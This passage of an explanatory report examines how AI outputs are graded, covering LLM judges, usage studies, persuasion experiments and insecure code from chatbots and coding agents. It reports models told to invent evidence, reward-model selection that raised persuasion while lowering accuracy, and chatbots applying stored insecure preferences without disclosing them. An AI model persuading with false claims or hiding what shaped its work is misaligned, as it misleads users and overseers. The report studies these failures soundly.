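Some disagreements between the experts were larger. One prompt describes a lottery winner who spends $1.50 on the first day, $3 on the second, $4.50 on the third, and so on up to $300 on the last day. One response gave the right total, $30,150, but explained it confusingly. One expert gave it 3 and the other 5.

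To test the judges, Zhong and colleagues calculated the correlation between each judge's scores and the experts' average scores. A correlation of 1 means that the two sets of scores rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means that they have no linear relationship. These are the results for GPT-4o, the judge with the highest correlation overall:

| Pair | First ability alone | Second ability alone | Both together |
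|---|---|---|---|
| Coding and reasoning | 0.624 | 0.731 | 0.664 |
| Image recognition and reasoning | 0.760 | 0.731 | 0.775 |
| Tool use and coding | 0.629 | 0.624 | 0.639 |
| Tool use and reasoning | 0.629 | 0.731 | 0.729 |
| Long context and coding | 0.594 | 0.624 | 0.593 |
| Spanish and reasoning | 0.594 | 0.731 | 0.772 |
| Spanish and image recognition | 0.594 | 0.760 | 0.669 |

Judges did not always do worse on combined tasks. The last figure in each row, for the combined task, is the lowest in only one row, and there by 0.001. The researchers tested four judges, one of them without the image tasks, which gives 26 comparisons between a combined task and its two separate abilities. The correlation on the combined task was higher than on both abilities in 10 comparisons, between the two in 10, and lower than both in 6. Each correlation is based on 300 responses, so differences of a few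 hundredths could be due to chance.

This is good evidence against the claim that LLM judges fail whenever a task combines abilities. It is also consistent with the earlier argument about separate graders, because that argument doesn't apply to a judge that receives the whole answer.

However, the judges had a lot of help. When a judge scored a response, it also received the other two responses to the same prompt, each with two expert scores and two written explanations. For the lottery problem, one expert wrote that $30,150 is correct. A judge with that explanation can mark a different total wrong without doing any arithmetic.

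This help raised GPT-4o's overall correlation with the experts considerably, from 0.578 with no rated responses to 0.655 with one and 0.697 with two. Krumdick and colleagues found a similar effect in finance, where an expert's answer let judges grade questions they could not answer themselves. Zhong and colleagues don't report the figures without rated responses separately for single and combined tasks. Judges may do worse on combined tasks when they work unaided, as they usually must when grading answers to new requests.

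Rated responses may also lead a judge to focus on faults that experts have already pointed out. Zhong and colleagues give one example to show how reliable the method is. Trains leave two cities 240 miles apart at the same time, one travelling 15 miles per hour faster than the other. After three hours they are 90 miles apart. A response by the model o1-preview gives speeds of 17.5 and 32.5 miles per hour, which is right if the trains have not yet passed each other. If they have, the speeds are 47.5 and 62.5 miles per hour.

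GPT-4o gave the response 4 out of 5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave it 3.5. Both criticised the way it handled an unclear reference to a third city, a problem that also appears in their notes on the rated responses. Neither mentioned that the trains could have passed each other. This single example tests only one ability, but it shows how a judge can write a careful evaluation and still miss half of the solution.

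A high correlation with experts' scores also doesn't guarantee a high catch rate for every kind of fault. Suppose a judge scores clarity and arithmetic well but never detects when a conclusion doesn't follow from the figures. If few responses have that fault, the judge's scores can still track the experts' closely. CrossEval's correlations may also be higher than a developer would get in practice, because the researchers deliberately collected responses of low, medium and high quality, which are easier to tell apart than several answers from one good model.

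GIM reports newer figures, but they measure agreement among judges. Patel and colleagues had five LLM judges score the same responses, and the average correlation between pairs of judges was 0.919. Agreement this high makes model rankings depend less on the choice of judge. It doesn't show that the judges would agree with experts, because judges also agree with each other when they all miss the same broken link.

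### How many requests are mixed

Usage reports from AI companies often hide mixed requests by giving each conversation a single label. According to OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT*, three-quarters of ChatGPT conversations are about practical guidance, seeking information or writing. *openai classifier prompts*, published by cipherself, contains a copy of one of the company's classifier prompts. When a conversation involves several capabilities, the classifier has to choose the one most relevant to the last message. If a user asks for an analysis of some sales data and then for a letter based on it, the conversation counts as writing.

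Two Microsoft studies allow several labels per conversation. Both use O\*NET, a US government database that breaks occupations down into tasks and activities, including 332 "intermediate work activities". Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues (2025), in *Working with AI*, had a language model find every matching activity in about 100,000 US conversations with Bing Copilot in 2024. They labelled the user's goal separately from what the AI did to help. Counts, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI in the Enterprise*, applied nearly the same method to 105,000 conversations with Microsoft's workplace assistant in February 2026.

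In *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling*, Suh and Chang (2026) labelled conversations from three public collections using broader categories called functions, such as generating content and analysing information. The categories come from the AI Observatory, which MIT Media Lab's *We still don't know how people are really using AI* describes as an effort to provide evidence independent of AI companies.

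| Conversations | What the labels describe | Average labels per conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Bing Copilot, 2024 | Work activities in the user's goal | About 3 |
| Bing Copilot, 2024 | Work activities in the AI's actions | About 6 |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot, 2026 | Work activities in the user's goal | 1.68 |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot, 2026 | Work activities in the AI's actions | 3.26 |
| WildChat | Functions | About 2.3 |
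| LMSYS-Chat-1M | Functions | About 2.1 |
| ShareGPT | Functions | About 3.3 |

In both Microsoft studies, most conversations had more than one work activity on each side. So the share of mixed conversations is over half by Microsoft's definition and zero by OpenAI's, which doesn't allow them. The average number of functions per conversation doesn't show what share are mixed, because an average of two could mean that every conversation has two functions, or that half have one and half have three.

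The lower figures for 2026 don't show that requests became simpler, because the two Microsoft products have different users, and Counts and colleagues used a smaller model that considered only the 20 most likely activities. Such labels are also uncertain. When Tomlinson and colleagues checked 195 conversations, agreement (Cohen's kappa) was about 0.51 between two people and 0.40 between people and the model.

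A more basic problem is that several activities don't necessarily require more than one kind of expertise. Common labels for the AI's actions begin with "provide", "explain", "teach" or "assist". One explanation of a tax rule could match several of these labels, but a single tax specialist could grade it. The studies also count activities across a whole conversation, which can include separate requests. If a user asks for a Python function and later for a birthday poem, neither answer is hybrid.

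Both problems make mixed requests seem more common than they are, but labels can also hide mixed requests. For example, the library letter might match only an activity such as writing correspondence, with no label for the division it involves.

Other sources are more relevant to grading, but they still don't give the share of tasks that combine abilities. LMArena's *Re-introducing Vision Arena Categories* explains that the site, where people compare models' answers, can tag a single message with more than one category. A message is a better unit than a conversation because it corresponds to one answer. *Evaluating LLM Metrics Through Real-World Capabilities* (2025) matched the 100 most common tasks in Anthropic's usage data with the capabilities they require, and many tasks needed several. But the researchers wrote the example prompts themselves, so the matches show what a task could involve,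 not what users asked for.

The share of hybrid answers in one source might not apply to another. Suh and Chang trained a classifier to identify which of seven collections a conversation came from, using only the user's messages. It was right 53% of the time, compared with 14% by chance. When they selected conversations so that pairs of collections had the same mix of topics, functions, follow-up patterns and lengths, the classifier could still tell the collections apart 75% to 83% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. People evidently write different requests in different settings, and the share of hybrid answers probably varies too.

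None of these studies measures the share of individual requests whose answers need competence in two domains. Researchers could measure it by sampling requests and recording which of a developer's graders each answer needs. The result would depend on the graders as well as the users. If one grader became reliable on both arithmetic and prose, an answer that combined only those two would no longer need separate graders.

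### A formula for missed faults

With the right data, a developer could estimate how many faulty hybrid outputs get past its graders:

share of all outputs that are hybrid, faulty and missed = h × f × (1 − c)

Here h is the share of outputs that are hybrid, f is the share of hybrid outputs that contain a fault, and c is the catch rate, the share of those faulty outputs that the graders flag. Suppose, for illustration, that h is 0.3, f is 0.1 and c is 0.4. Of 1,000 outputs, 300 are hybrid and 30 of those are faulty. The graders flag 12 of the 30 and miss 18, so the faulty hybrid outputs they miss make up 1.8% of all outputs (0.3 × 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.018).

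The catch rate is an average, so it can hide large differences between kinds of fault. Suppose that 10 of the 30 faulty outputs have a broken link that no grader examines, and that the graders catch 12 of the other 20. The overall catch rate is 0.4, but it is zero for the outputs with broken links and 0.6 for the rest.

The three factors also have to use the same definition of a hybrid output. A looser definition might raise h from 0.3 to 0.6 by counting another 300 of every 1,000 outputs as hybrids. If these were simpler outputs and only 2% were faulty, the 600 hybrids would include 36 faulty ones, and f would fall from 0.1 to 0.06. With the same catch rate, the graders would miss about 22 faulty hybrids in every 1,000 outputs. Someone who combined the higher h from one study with the old f from another would incorrectly calculate 36.

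This is a real risk because no study has measured all three factors on the same outputs. The only data on h come from the usage studies, which count work activities or functions across whole conversations.

CrossEval's scores are a poor substitute for f. An average rating doesn't separate many small faults from a few serious ones, and most of the prompts are hard by design. The share of poor responses among the 4,200 that experts rated wouldn't work either, because the researchers chose those responses to vary in quality. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) uses more natural data, a random sample of 100,000 English WildChat conversations that excludes immediate refusals and adversarial or explicit chats. But it covers all kinds of conversations, not only those with hybrid answers, and the models were mainly GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, used between April 2023 and May 2024.

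Agreement between judges and experts is not enough to determine c. Measuring c directly requires outputs whose faults the tester already knows. Without measurement, c is known only for unchecked links, where it is zero, as derived earlier.

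## Political persuasion built on factual claims

To estimate how many faults get past a grader, researchers need outputs graded for more than one quality, and experiments on political persuasion provide many. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had language models try to change people's minds about policy. They measured how far opinions moved and, separately, how many of the models' factual claims were accurate. In some conversations, a reward model chose the replies it predicted would be most persuasive, without assessing their accuracy. The results therefore show what can happen to accuracy when a grader selects for persuasiveness.

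### How the experiments measured persuasion and accuracy

In three studies published in *Science*, UK adults rated their agreement with a policy stance from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with a model instructed to persuade them of it, and rated their agreement again. Most people in the control group chatted with a model about something non-political, such as cats or office work. The persuasive effect is the difference between the two groups' average agreement afterwards, in percentage points. The studies ran from December 2024 to May 2025 and covered 19 models and 707 stances. Across the three studies, 42,357 people took part a total of 76,977 times.

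To measure accuracy, the researchers had GPT-4o extract 466,769 checkable claims from the models' messages. A version of GPT-4o with web search then rated each claim from 0 to 100, and a claim counted as accurate if it scored above 50. By this measure, 81% of the claims were accurate. Two professional fact-checkers also rated the claims in 198 messages, and their average scores correlated with the automated ones at 0.84. All 198 messages came from one version of GPT-4o, so the automated checker may be less reliable on claims by other models.

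Like *FActScore*, this method checks claims one at a time. The extraction prompt required each claim to contain all the context needed to check it without the passage. This makes a claim easier to look up, but the checker gets no information about what the claim was supposed to prove.

### Choosing the most persuasive reply

The reward model was a version of GPT-4o that the researchers fine-tuned on 56,283 earlier conversations. They cut the conversations off at different points and trained the model to predict how persuasive each would be by the end. To prevent overfitting, they also trained it on other targets, none of which was accuracy: the person's next message, whether the person would give the latest message a thumbs up, and the person's ratings of the conversation for enjoyment, learning, argument quality and empathy.

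During a live conversation, a second model wrote 12 candidate replies at each turn (20 in the third study). The reward model scored them, and the participant received the highest-scoring one. The model that wrote the replies did not change, so any effect came from selection alone.

Selecting the highest-scoring reply can make an occasional fault common. Suppose one reply in ten has a certain fault, the candidates are independent, and the reward model always scores a faulty reply above a sound one. With 12 candidates, participants would receive a faulty reply whenever at least one candidate had the fault, which is 72% of the time (1 − 0.9¹²) instead of 10%. With 20 candidates, the figure would be 88%.

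The measured effect was much smaller. In two open models, Llama 3.1 8B and 405B, selection by the reward model raised persuasion by 2.32 points, from a baseline of 7.3, and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.22 points. This suggests the reward model's scores were only loosely related to accuracy. In commercial models, selection raised persuasion by only 0.63 points on average. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues suggest that these models write more consistent replies, so there is less variation to select from.

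| Change | Effect on persuasion (points) | Effect on share of claims rated accurate (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model chooses the reply (open models) | +2.32 | −2.22 |
| Fine-tuning on persuasive conversations (open models) | +0.26, not significant | +4.89 |
| GPT-4o of March 2025 in place of GPT-4o of August 2024 | +3.50 | −12.53 |
| Llama 3.1 405B told to invent facts, compared with being told to use facts | −0.73, not significant | −2.51 |

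The fine-tuning result shows that a method based on persuasion can leave accuracy intact. When the researchers trained the open models to imitate 9,270 conversations that had moved opinions more than expected, accuracy rose and persuasion barely changed. The effects of fine-tuning and the reward model add up to a gain of about 2.6 points in persuasion and 2.7 points in accuracy over open models with neither.

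Differences in the prompts may account for part of the 4.89 points. The open models without fine-tuning were prompted with one of eight persuasion strategies, while the fine-tuned ones were not, and at least one of those strategies lowers accuracy in some models.

The two versions of GPT-4o differ the most in accuracy. They are probably about the same size, and the researchers attribute the later version's lower accuracy to OpenAI's further training. OpenAI has not published the details of that training, so nobody outside the company can tell whether a reward for persuasive or pleasing answers caused the drop.

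### Telling a model to use facts

The prompt had a larger effect on accuracy than the reward model did. The most persuasive of the eight strategies was to prompt the model to lead with evidence, cite specific studies and focus on information the person was unlikely to know. Across all models, this "information prompt" had a persuasive effect of 10.60 points, compared with 8.34 for a simple instruction to be persuasive. It also made some of the most persuasive models less accurate.

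| Model | Claims rated accurate, information prompt | Claims rated accurate, other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o of March 2025 | 62% | 78% |
| GPT-4.5, second study | 56% | 70% |
| GPT-4.5, third study | 72% | 82% |

GPT-4.5 with the information prompt scored 16 points higher in the third study than in the second, so differences within a study are more reliable than the absolute scores.

The prompt contained no instruction to give false information, but it called for facts that people were unlikely to have heard and raised GPT-4o's output from fewer than 10 claims per conversation to more than 25. A model that has to supply many little-known facts will probably run out of ones it can state accurately. If GPT-4o went from 10 claims at 78% accuracy to 25 at 62%, the number of accurate claims would roughly double, from about 8 to about 16, while the number of inaccurate ones would rise from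 about 2 to between 9 and 10.

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues also estimated what happens when someone combines the most persuasive model, prompt, training and personal information about the user. They used a statistical model to pick out the 500 conversations likely to be most persuasive. These moved opinions by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 on average. They contained 22.5 claims each, 30.0% of them inaccurate, compared with an average of 5.6 claims, 16.0% of them inaccurate. That is nearly 7 inaccurate claims per conversation, compared with about 1.

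A later experiment in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) did not reproduce the information prompt's advantage. It tested the same prompt with four newer models on two US policy issues, and on average the prompt was no more persuasive than a plain request to persuade. It slightly increased the effect of Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4, but GPT-4.1's effect fell from 17.1 to 12.7 points. These figures are changes in the share of people who took the chatbot's side, so they are not comparable with the ones above. Perhaps some newer models already argue with facts without being told to. A developer can't assume that the trade-off found in GPT-4o applies to another model.

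### Whether false claims are more persuasive

Persuasive conversations may contain more false claims as a by-product of the model making many claims. The evidence favours this explanation over the alternative, which is that false claims persuade better than true ones because a model can invent whatever suits its argument.

The researchers tested whether fabrication makes a model more persuasive by telling Llama 3.1 405B to make up evidence whenever that would be more persuasive than the truth. The model was not significantly more or less persuasive than with the ordinary information prompt. But the test was weak, because the share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.51 percentage points. The model may have ignored the instruction much of the time, and such a small change was unlikely to have a large effect on opinions.

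A second analysis compared all the experimental conditions. Conditions with more claims were more persuasive, but for a given number of claims, conditions with more inaccurate claims were not significantly more persuasive in any of the studies. This analysis covers much larger differences in accuracy than the direct test, although the conditions also differed in other ways.

The number of claims explains only part of the effect, though. Across the eight prompts, each additional claim went with a gain of about 0.30 points. In the open models, the reward model added 1.15 claims per conversation, which at that rate would account for about 0.35 of its 2.32-point gain. Most of the gain must have come from something else about the replies it chose, such as their arguments or presentation.

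Even if false claims are no more persuasive than true ones, rewarding a model for persuasion gives it no reason to avoid them. A false claim that is easy to produce receives about the same reward as a true one that takes care to get right.

### Claim density in humans and AI

The number of claims also helps explain why AI systems now persuade better than skilled people in text conversations. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared models with several groups, including 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the policy issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and earned bonuses for results. The models were given the information-based strategy from the earlier experiments.

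The models still won. The researchers then gave 43 of the debaters two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. They also ran a version of the AI that had to write messages about as short as the debaters' own, and about as slowly.

| Persuader | Words per message | Checkable claims per conversation | Persuasive effect (points) |
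|---|---|---|---|
| Elite debaters | 54 | About 3 | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 59 | Between 4 and 5 | 9.7 |
| Constrained AI | 55 | About 12 | About 9.7 |
| Unconstrained AI | 294 | About 37 | 13.9 |

(The debaters' claim counts are estimates, based on the report that coaching added about 1.6 claims, an increase of 54%.)

Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. Once the researchers adjusted for the number of claims, the difference between AI and humans was no longer significant. But the constrained AI only tied with the coached debaters, despite making more than twice as many claims. The constraint changed length and speed as well as the number of claims, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of claims. However, in an analysis that included both the number of claims and the number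 of words, claims were more strongly associated with persuasion.

The number of accurate claims accounted for less of the variation (75%) than the total number of claims (89%). Inaccurate claims were also about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones, which supports the by-product explanation.

The participants were poor graders of accuracy. After each conversation, they rated whether their partner had lied or made things up, but these ratings had a correlation of only 0.05 with the share of inaccurate claims. They felt they had learned a lot whether they heard more accurate claims or more inaccurate ones. Developers therefore can't rely on users' ratings of how informative an answer was to judge whether it was true. The first reward model's extra training on "learning" ratings would have given it little protection against inaccurate claims.

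The effects on opinion mostly faded. Among people the researchers contacted again five to ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

### What a fact-checker would catch

When the only grader predicts persuasion, inaccurate claims go unchecked. Developers can add a second grader to check accuracy. The automated checker in the 2025 experiments could have rejected candidate replies with low-rated claims before the participant received them, although running a web search for every claim in 12 or 20 candidates would be slow and expensive.

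Such a filter might reduce persuasion only slightly. If each claim adds 0.30 points, removing all of the roughly 7 inaccurate claims from the most persuasive conversations would lower the 15.9-point effect by about 2 points. Replacing them with accurate claims might barely lower it at all. Nobody ran this experiment, so both estimates rest on averages from other conditions.

The filter's success at catching false claims would depend on the checker, and many persuasive claims contain numbers. *The CLEF-2026 CheckThat! Lab* (2026), which describes a shared fact-checking competition, reports that numerical claims are harder for language models to verify than other claims. It also describes a "Numeric-Truth Effect", in which numbers make a claim seem more credible than it should. The competition's 2026 task scores a model's explanation as well as its verdict, which helps identify models that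 reach the right verdict for a bad reason.

An AI checker might find the correct statistic and still approve a claim that misstates it. *NumPert* (2025) gave models claims together with evidence, then altered the numbers in the claims. All the leading models it tested were highly vulnerable to these changes.

Developers also have to decide what to do when a checker can't reach a verdict. For *Facts are Harder Than Opinions* (2025), five models checked 61,514 claims in several languages. GPT-4o was the most accurate, at 73.31%, but it gave no verdict on 43.02% of the claims. (The two figures add up to more than 100%, so the accuracy figure must leave out the undecided claims.)

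If those rates held for false claims, GPT-4o would reject about 42 out of every 100, wrongly approve 15 and leave 43 undecided. A filter that let undecided claims through would catch 42% of false claims. A filter that blocked them would catch 85%, but it would also block 58% of true claims if the same rates held for those. Sending undecided claims to a person would avoid this choice, but that person would have to check 43% of all claims. GPT-4o is now an old model, and current ones with web search should do better, but anyone using a checker that can decline to answer still has to decide how to handle undecided claims.

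### True figures that support a false conclusion

A perfect fact-checker would still miss arguments that mislead with true figures. Suppose a chatbot has the task of persuading residents that their city should end its e-scooter hire scheme, and that the city's records are as follows:

| Year | Injuries | Trips | Injuries per 100,000 trips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 60 | 200,000 | 30 |
| 2022 | 40 | 250,000 | 16 |
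| 2023 | 48 | 400,000 | 12 |
| 2024 | 60 | 600,000 | 10 |

The chatbot writes, "Scooter injuries rose 50% between 2022 and 2024, from 40 to 60 a year. How much more dangerous do they have to get before the council acts?"

The figures are right, since 60 is 50% more than 40. But the message misleads in two ways. The first is its choice of baseline. The year 2022 had the fewest injuries, and a comparison with 2021 would show no change at all. The second is the missing denominator. Injuries rose partly because people made many more trips, and the danger of a trip depends on the rate:

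change in rate = change in injuries ÷ change in trips = (60 ÷ 40) ÷ (600,000 ÷ 250,000) = 1.5 ÷ 2.4 = 0.625

The rate therefore fell by 37.5% between 2022 and 2024. When trips grow faster than injuries, the number of injuries can rise while each trip becomes safer.

A program that recomputes percentages would pass this message. A fact-checker that works claim by claim would extract something like "Scooter injuries in the city rose from 40 in 2022 to 60 in 2024", find the records and rate it as accurate. It might well skip the question about danger because it isn't phrased as a claim. A reward model for persuasion might score this message higher than one that gave all four years. None of the three would then check whether the accurate figures support the conclusion.

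The link in the scooter message is harder to check than the one in the charity's newsletter. A careful reader could tell from the newsletter alone that a rise in donations doesn't show how the number of donors changed. The scooter message omits the figures that would expose the problem. An LLM judge that received the whole message would find that it gives no number of trips, if it checked, but it would need the city's records to establish that the rate had fallen.

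The right figures also depend on the conclusion. If the chatbot were arguing that the local hospital needs more staff than it did in 2022, the number of injuries would be more relevant than the rate, and the 50% rise would be fair evidence. A grader therefore has to identify the conclusion, decide which comparison would support it, and then look for the data. As a start, a model could write out what a typical reader would conclude, such as "scooter trips are becoming more dangerous", and send that sentence to the fact-checker as a separate claim. The checker could then reject it if it had access to the number of trips.

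*FActScore* did no better than chance on Zheng and colleagues' reordered summaries, which were also true in their parts and misleading as a whole. But those summaries retold stories, so the result applies to statistical arguments only by analogy. A judge of the scooter message would also need information that the message leaves out.

The persuasion experiments did not measure this kind of fault, since the 81% figure describes only individual claims. Selecting for persuasion could make misleading arguments more common, because a carefully chosen comparison often sounds stronger than a complete one. Adding a fact-checker could increase the effect, since it would remove replies with false claims and make it more likely that the most persuasive reply left is a misleading one. But good evidence also persuades people, and the reward model had only a small effect on accuracy, so its effect on misleading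 arguments might also be small.

Human persuaders also choose their figures selectively. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues point out that much political advocacy is already selective or misleading, and argue that AI should be judged against what people would otherwise hear. In their experiments, some models made more accurate claims than the human persuaders and others were far less accurate. To compare how misleading the arguments were, someone would have to grade how each side used its figures. The research teams could do this with their existing conversations, but outsiders mostly can't because the teams have withheld nearly all the transcripts. They did so to protect participants' privacy and, in the later study, also to keep others from using the transcripts to train persuasive models.

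## Code delivered with advice or with a research report

A chatbot usually explains the code it writes, and an AI system that does research writes a paper about its experiments. A developer can check the code by running it, but that doesn't show whether the text describes the code correctly or leaves out something the reader needs to know.

### A short script and its explanation

A developer on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, had a script that visited a list of websites and recorded their addresses, but each address ended in an unwanted "%0A". *Do LLMs Consider Security?* (Sajadi, Le and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 all explained the problem and suggested the right fix, but none mentioned that the script also turned off a security check.

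Here is a shortened version of the script with the fix:

```python
for line in open("sites.txt"):
    page = requests.get(line.strip(), timeout=(2, 5), verify=False)
    print(page.url)
```

Suppose a model adds this explanation: "Each line in the file ends with a newline character, which becomes %0A in the address. Calling strip() removes it. If a site is too slow to respond, the script moves on to the next one." Three specialised graders could examine the answer.

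| Grader | What it checks | Likely verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Unit test | Whether the script prints the expected addresses for a sample file | Pass |
| Security scanner | Whether the code contains known insecure patterns | Flags `verify=False` |
| Prose judge | Whether the explanation is clear and well organised | Pass |

The last sentence of the explanation is wrong. The script stops with an error when a site takes too long, because nothing in it handles the delay. A unit test with a slow site could reveal this, but it would check the script against what the test's author expected, not against the explanation. Correcting the sentence would probably not change any of the three verdicts.

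The explanation also doesn't warn the user about `verify=False`, which makes the script accept any certificate. Websites use certificates to prove their identity, so someone who can intercept the connection could impersonate a site. The scanner can detect the setting, but it examines only the code, so it gives the same verdict whether or not the explanation includes a warning.

The scanner would flag the code for turning off certificate checks whatever the script is for, but whether the code suits the user depends on facts outside the answer. Developers sometimes turn off the checks to reach a test server that has no proper certificate, and a good answer might leave them off and explain the risk. There is little reason to turn them off in a script that visits public websites, and they should stay on in any script that sends passwords to those sites.

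### How often models warned about insecure code

Sajadi and colleagues tested how often models give such warnings. They selected Python and JavaScript questions posted on Stack Overflow between 2015 and 2024 that contained code but didn't mention security. CodeQL, a security scanner, found insecure snippets in 4,935 of these questions, and the researchers kept 300 after manual checks.

In half of the 300 questions, another Stack Overflow user had pointed out the security problem. In the other half nobody had, and the researchers rewrote the code in those questions, for example by renaming variables, so that models would be less likely to recognise it from their training data. Three models each answered every question, and the researchers read all 900 answers.

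| Model | Warned when a Stack Overflow user had also done so | Warned when no user had, and the code was new to the model |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 40% | 17% |
| Llama 3 70B | 28% | 13% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 22% | 12% |

Sajadi and colleagues suggest that the models did better where users had given warnings because those discussions were in their training data. But the flaws that users pointed out may also have been easier to notice, and the rewritten questions had a wider variety of flaws, so the comparison can't show how much of the difference came from the training data. The kind of flaw mattered too. The models warned in 31% of cases where the code wrote sensitive information to a log file, but only 11% where it could let someone exhaust the computer's resources. All three models date from 2024, and newer ones may warn more often.

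When the models did give a warning, it was usually more informative than a Stack Overflow user's. The researchers recorded whether each warning explained the cause of the problem, how an attacker could exploit it and how to fix it. Users explained the cause in 82% of their warnings, compared with 91% for Claude 3 and 95% for the other two models on the same set of questions. Users and models both left out the exploit more often than the cause or the fix.

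The code in one question used JavaScript's `eval` function, which takes text and runs it as code. Claude 3 advised against `eval` for security reasons but offered no specific alternative. GPT-4 explained that `eval` could run an attacker's code and supplied a safer version.

A grader that only checks whether a warning is present would miss such differences. Sajadi and colleagues also examined 102 developer conversations with ChatGPT that mentioned security. In 54 of them the mention was broad, such as a reminder to keep privacy and security in mind. If that reminder appeared under the website script, it would meet a rubric criterion such as "mentions security", but it wouldn't help the user notice `verify=False`.

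The researchers then tried to get warnings on 50 questions where no model had given one. When they added "Address security vulnerabilities" to each question, GPT-4 gave a warning for 25 of them. When they added CodeQL's description of the flaw instead, it addressed the flaw in 44. But in 4 of the 50 answers it discussed only security and ignored the user's question.

Giving the scanner's findings to the model combines two specialised tools, one to find the flaw and one to explain it. The result depends on the scanner finding the flaw, which it always did in this test because the researchers had used the same scanner to choose the questions.

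Coding tools could also put warnings in the code itself. *Security of LLM-generated Code* (2026) examined 81 snippets from each of seven coding tools and found at least one vulnerability in 73% to 90% of them, depending on the tool. It suggests that tools add security warnings in a standard format, for example as code comments. A program could then check that a warning is present, but checking that the warning is right would take a more capable grader.

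### Preferences stored from earlier conversations

Chatbots can store a user's preferences and apply them in later conversations. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Insecure Coding Preferences in Long-Term Memory*, tested what happens when a stored preference is insecure. For each of 100 Python tasks, they asked the chatbot to remember a preference that would lead to a particular flaw, giving ease of debugging as the reason. They then gave the chatbot the task in three new conversations.

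For comparison, they ran the same tasks with memory turned off, and again with the preference typed into the prompt. The last column of the table multiplies the share of answers with vulnerable code by the share of those answers that had no warning.

| Chatbot and preference | Answers with vulnerable code | Vulnerable answers with a warning | All answers that were vulnerable and had no warning |
|---|---|---|---|
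| ChatGPT, none | 53.0% | 22.0% | 41% |
| ChatGPT, stored | 64.0% | 27.6% | 46% |
| ChatGPT, typed in the prompt | 61.3% | 67.4% | 20% |
| Gemini, none | 55.0% | 13.9% | 47% |
| Gemini, stored | 70.3% | 15.2% | 60% |
| Gemini, typed in the prompt | 62.0% | 57.5% | 26% |

Vulnerable answers were slightly more likely to carry a warning when the chatbot had stored a preference. Chen and colleagues conclude instead that stored preferences weaken a model's tendency to warn, because the share of answers that were vulnerable rose by more than the warning rate did. This comparison is misleading because the warning rate is a share of vulnerable answers, while the vulnerability rate is a share of all answers.

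The typed preferences provide better evidence of a problem. They led to almost as much vulnerable code as the stored ones, but both chatbots gave warnings far more often, perhaps because a preference in the prompt makes the insecure choice more prominent. A user who has forgotten an old preference needs the warning more but is less likely to get one.

The chatbots also rarely revealed that a stored preference had influenced the code. ChatGPT mentioned the preference in 2.3% of answers and Gemini in 10.3%. One task involved `pickle`, a Python module that can run hidden commands when it loads untrusted data. Gemini used it with and without the stored preference, but explained the danger only when there was no preference.

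A grader that receives only the latest question and answer can't trace a weak setting to an old debugging session. It would also need the stored preferences to check whether the code suits the new task. Another option is to check the preferences before the chatbot uses them. In the researchers' tests, a filter that did this detected all the risky preferences and returned the code to its usual level of security.

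The experiment doesn't show how often users store insecure preferences. The researchers wrote each preference to match the flaw that its task was designed to reveal, so the results apply only when a relevant preference exists. The chatbots ran GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, models from mid-2025 or earlier.

### Code that passes its tests but is insecure

Missing warnings matter more because functional tests often fail to catch insecure code. Code can produce the right output on every test and still have unsafe data handling, insecure functions or missing authorisation checks, which *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code* (2026) lists as typical flaws.

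*Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured how often this happens with coding agents, which are AI systems that edit and run code on their own. Its benchmark, SusVibes, has 186 tasks based on security fixes in open-source projects. For each task, the researchers took the project as it was before the fix, removed the affected feature and asked an agent to write it again. Tests from before the fix check whether the feature works, and tests that developers added with the fix check whether it is secure.

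One task involves a password-checking function in Django, a toolkit for building websites. If an account has no usable password, the secure version runs a fake check so that the response takes about as long as usual. An agent's version returned immediately. Its answer was correct, so it passed the functional tests, but an attacker could time the responses to find out which usernames exist.

SWE-agent with Claude 4 Sonnet did best in the study's functional tests. It wrote working code for 57.0% of the tasks, but the code was also secure for only 11.8% of the tasks, so 79% of its working solutions were insecure (1 − 11.8/57.0).

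Endor Labs' *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark* extends SusVibes to 200 tasks and has safeguards against agents that copy the known fix. The company sells security tools for coding agents, so it benefits if the problem looks serious. It published results for the newest models in *Fable 5.1 takes the top spot* (Compagna, 2026) and *GPT-6 Astra on Codex* (Compagna, 2026).

| Agent and model | Working | Working and secure | Share of working solutions that were insecure |
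|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent, Claude 4 Sonnet (2025) | 57.0% | 11.8% | 79% |
| Cursor, Claude Opus 4.6 (March 2026) | 84.9% | 11.2% | 87% |
| Cursor, GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | 84.9% | 24.0% | 72% |
| Codex, GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 82.1% | 34.1% | 58% |
| Claude Code, Claude Fable 5.1 (September 2026) | 87.2% | 37.4% | 57% |

Security has improved, but more than half of the newest models' working solutions still failed the security tests. Functional scores are also a poor guide to security. Cursor wrote working code equally often with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5, but wrote secure code about twice as often with GPT-5.5.

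These rates are probably higher than for ordinary code, because the researchers chose tasks for which a human developer had already written insecure code that passed the functional tests. But other benchmarks also show large gaps between correctness and security. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of research on code quality, reports that attacks succeeded against around half of the correct programs in BaxBench, which tests the server side of web applications. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) found in *SecureVibeBench* that the best agent's solutions were both correct and secure only 23.8% of the time.

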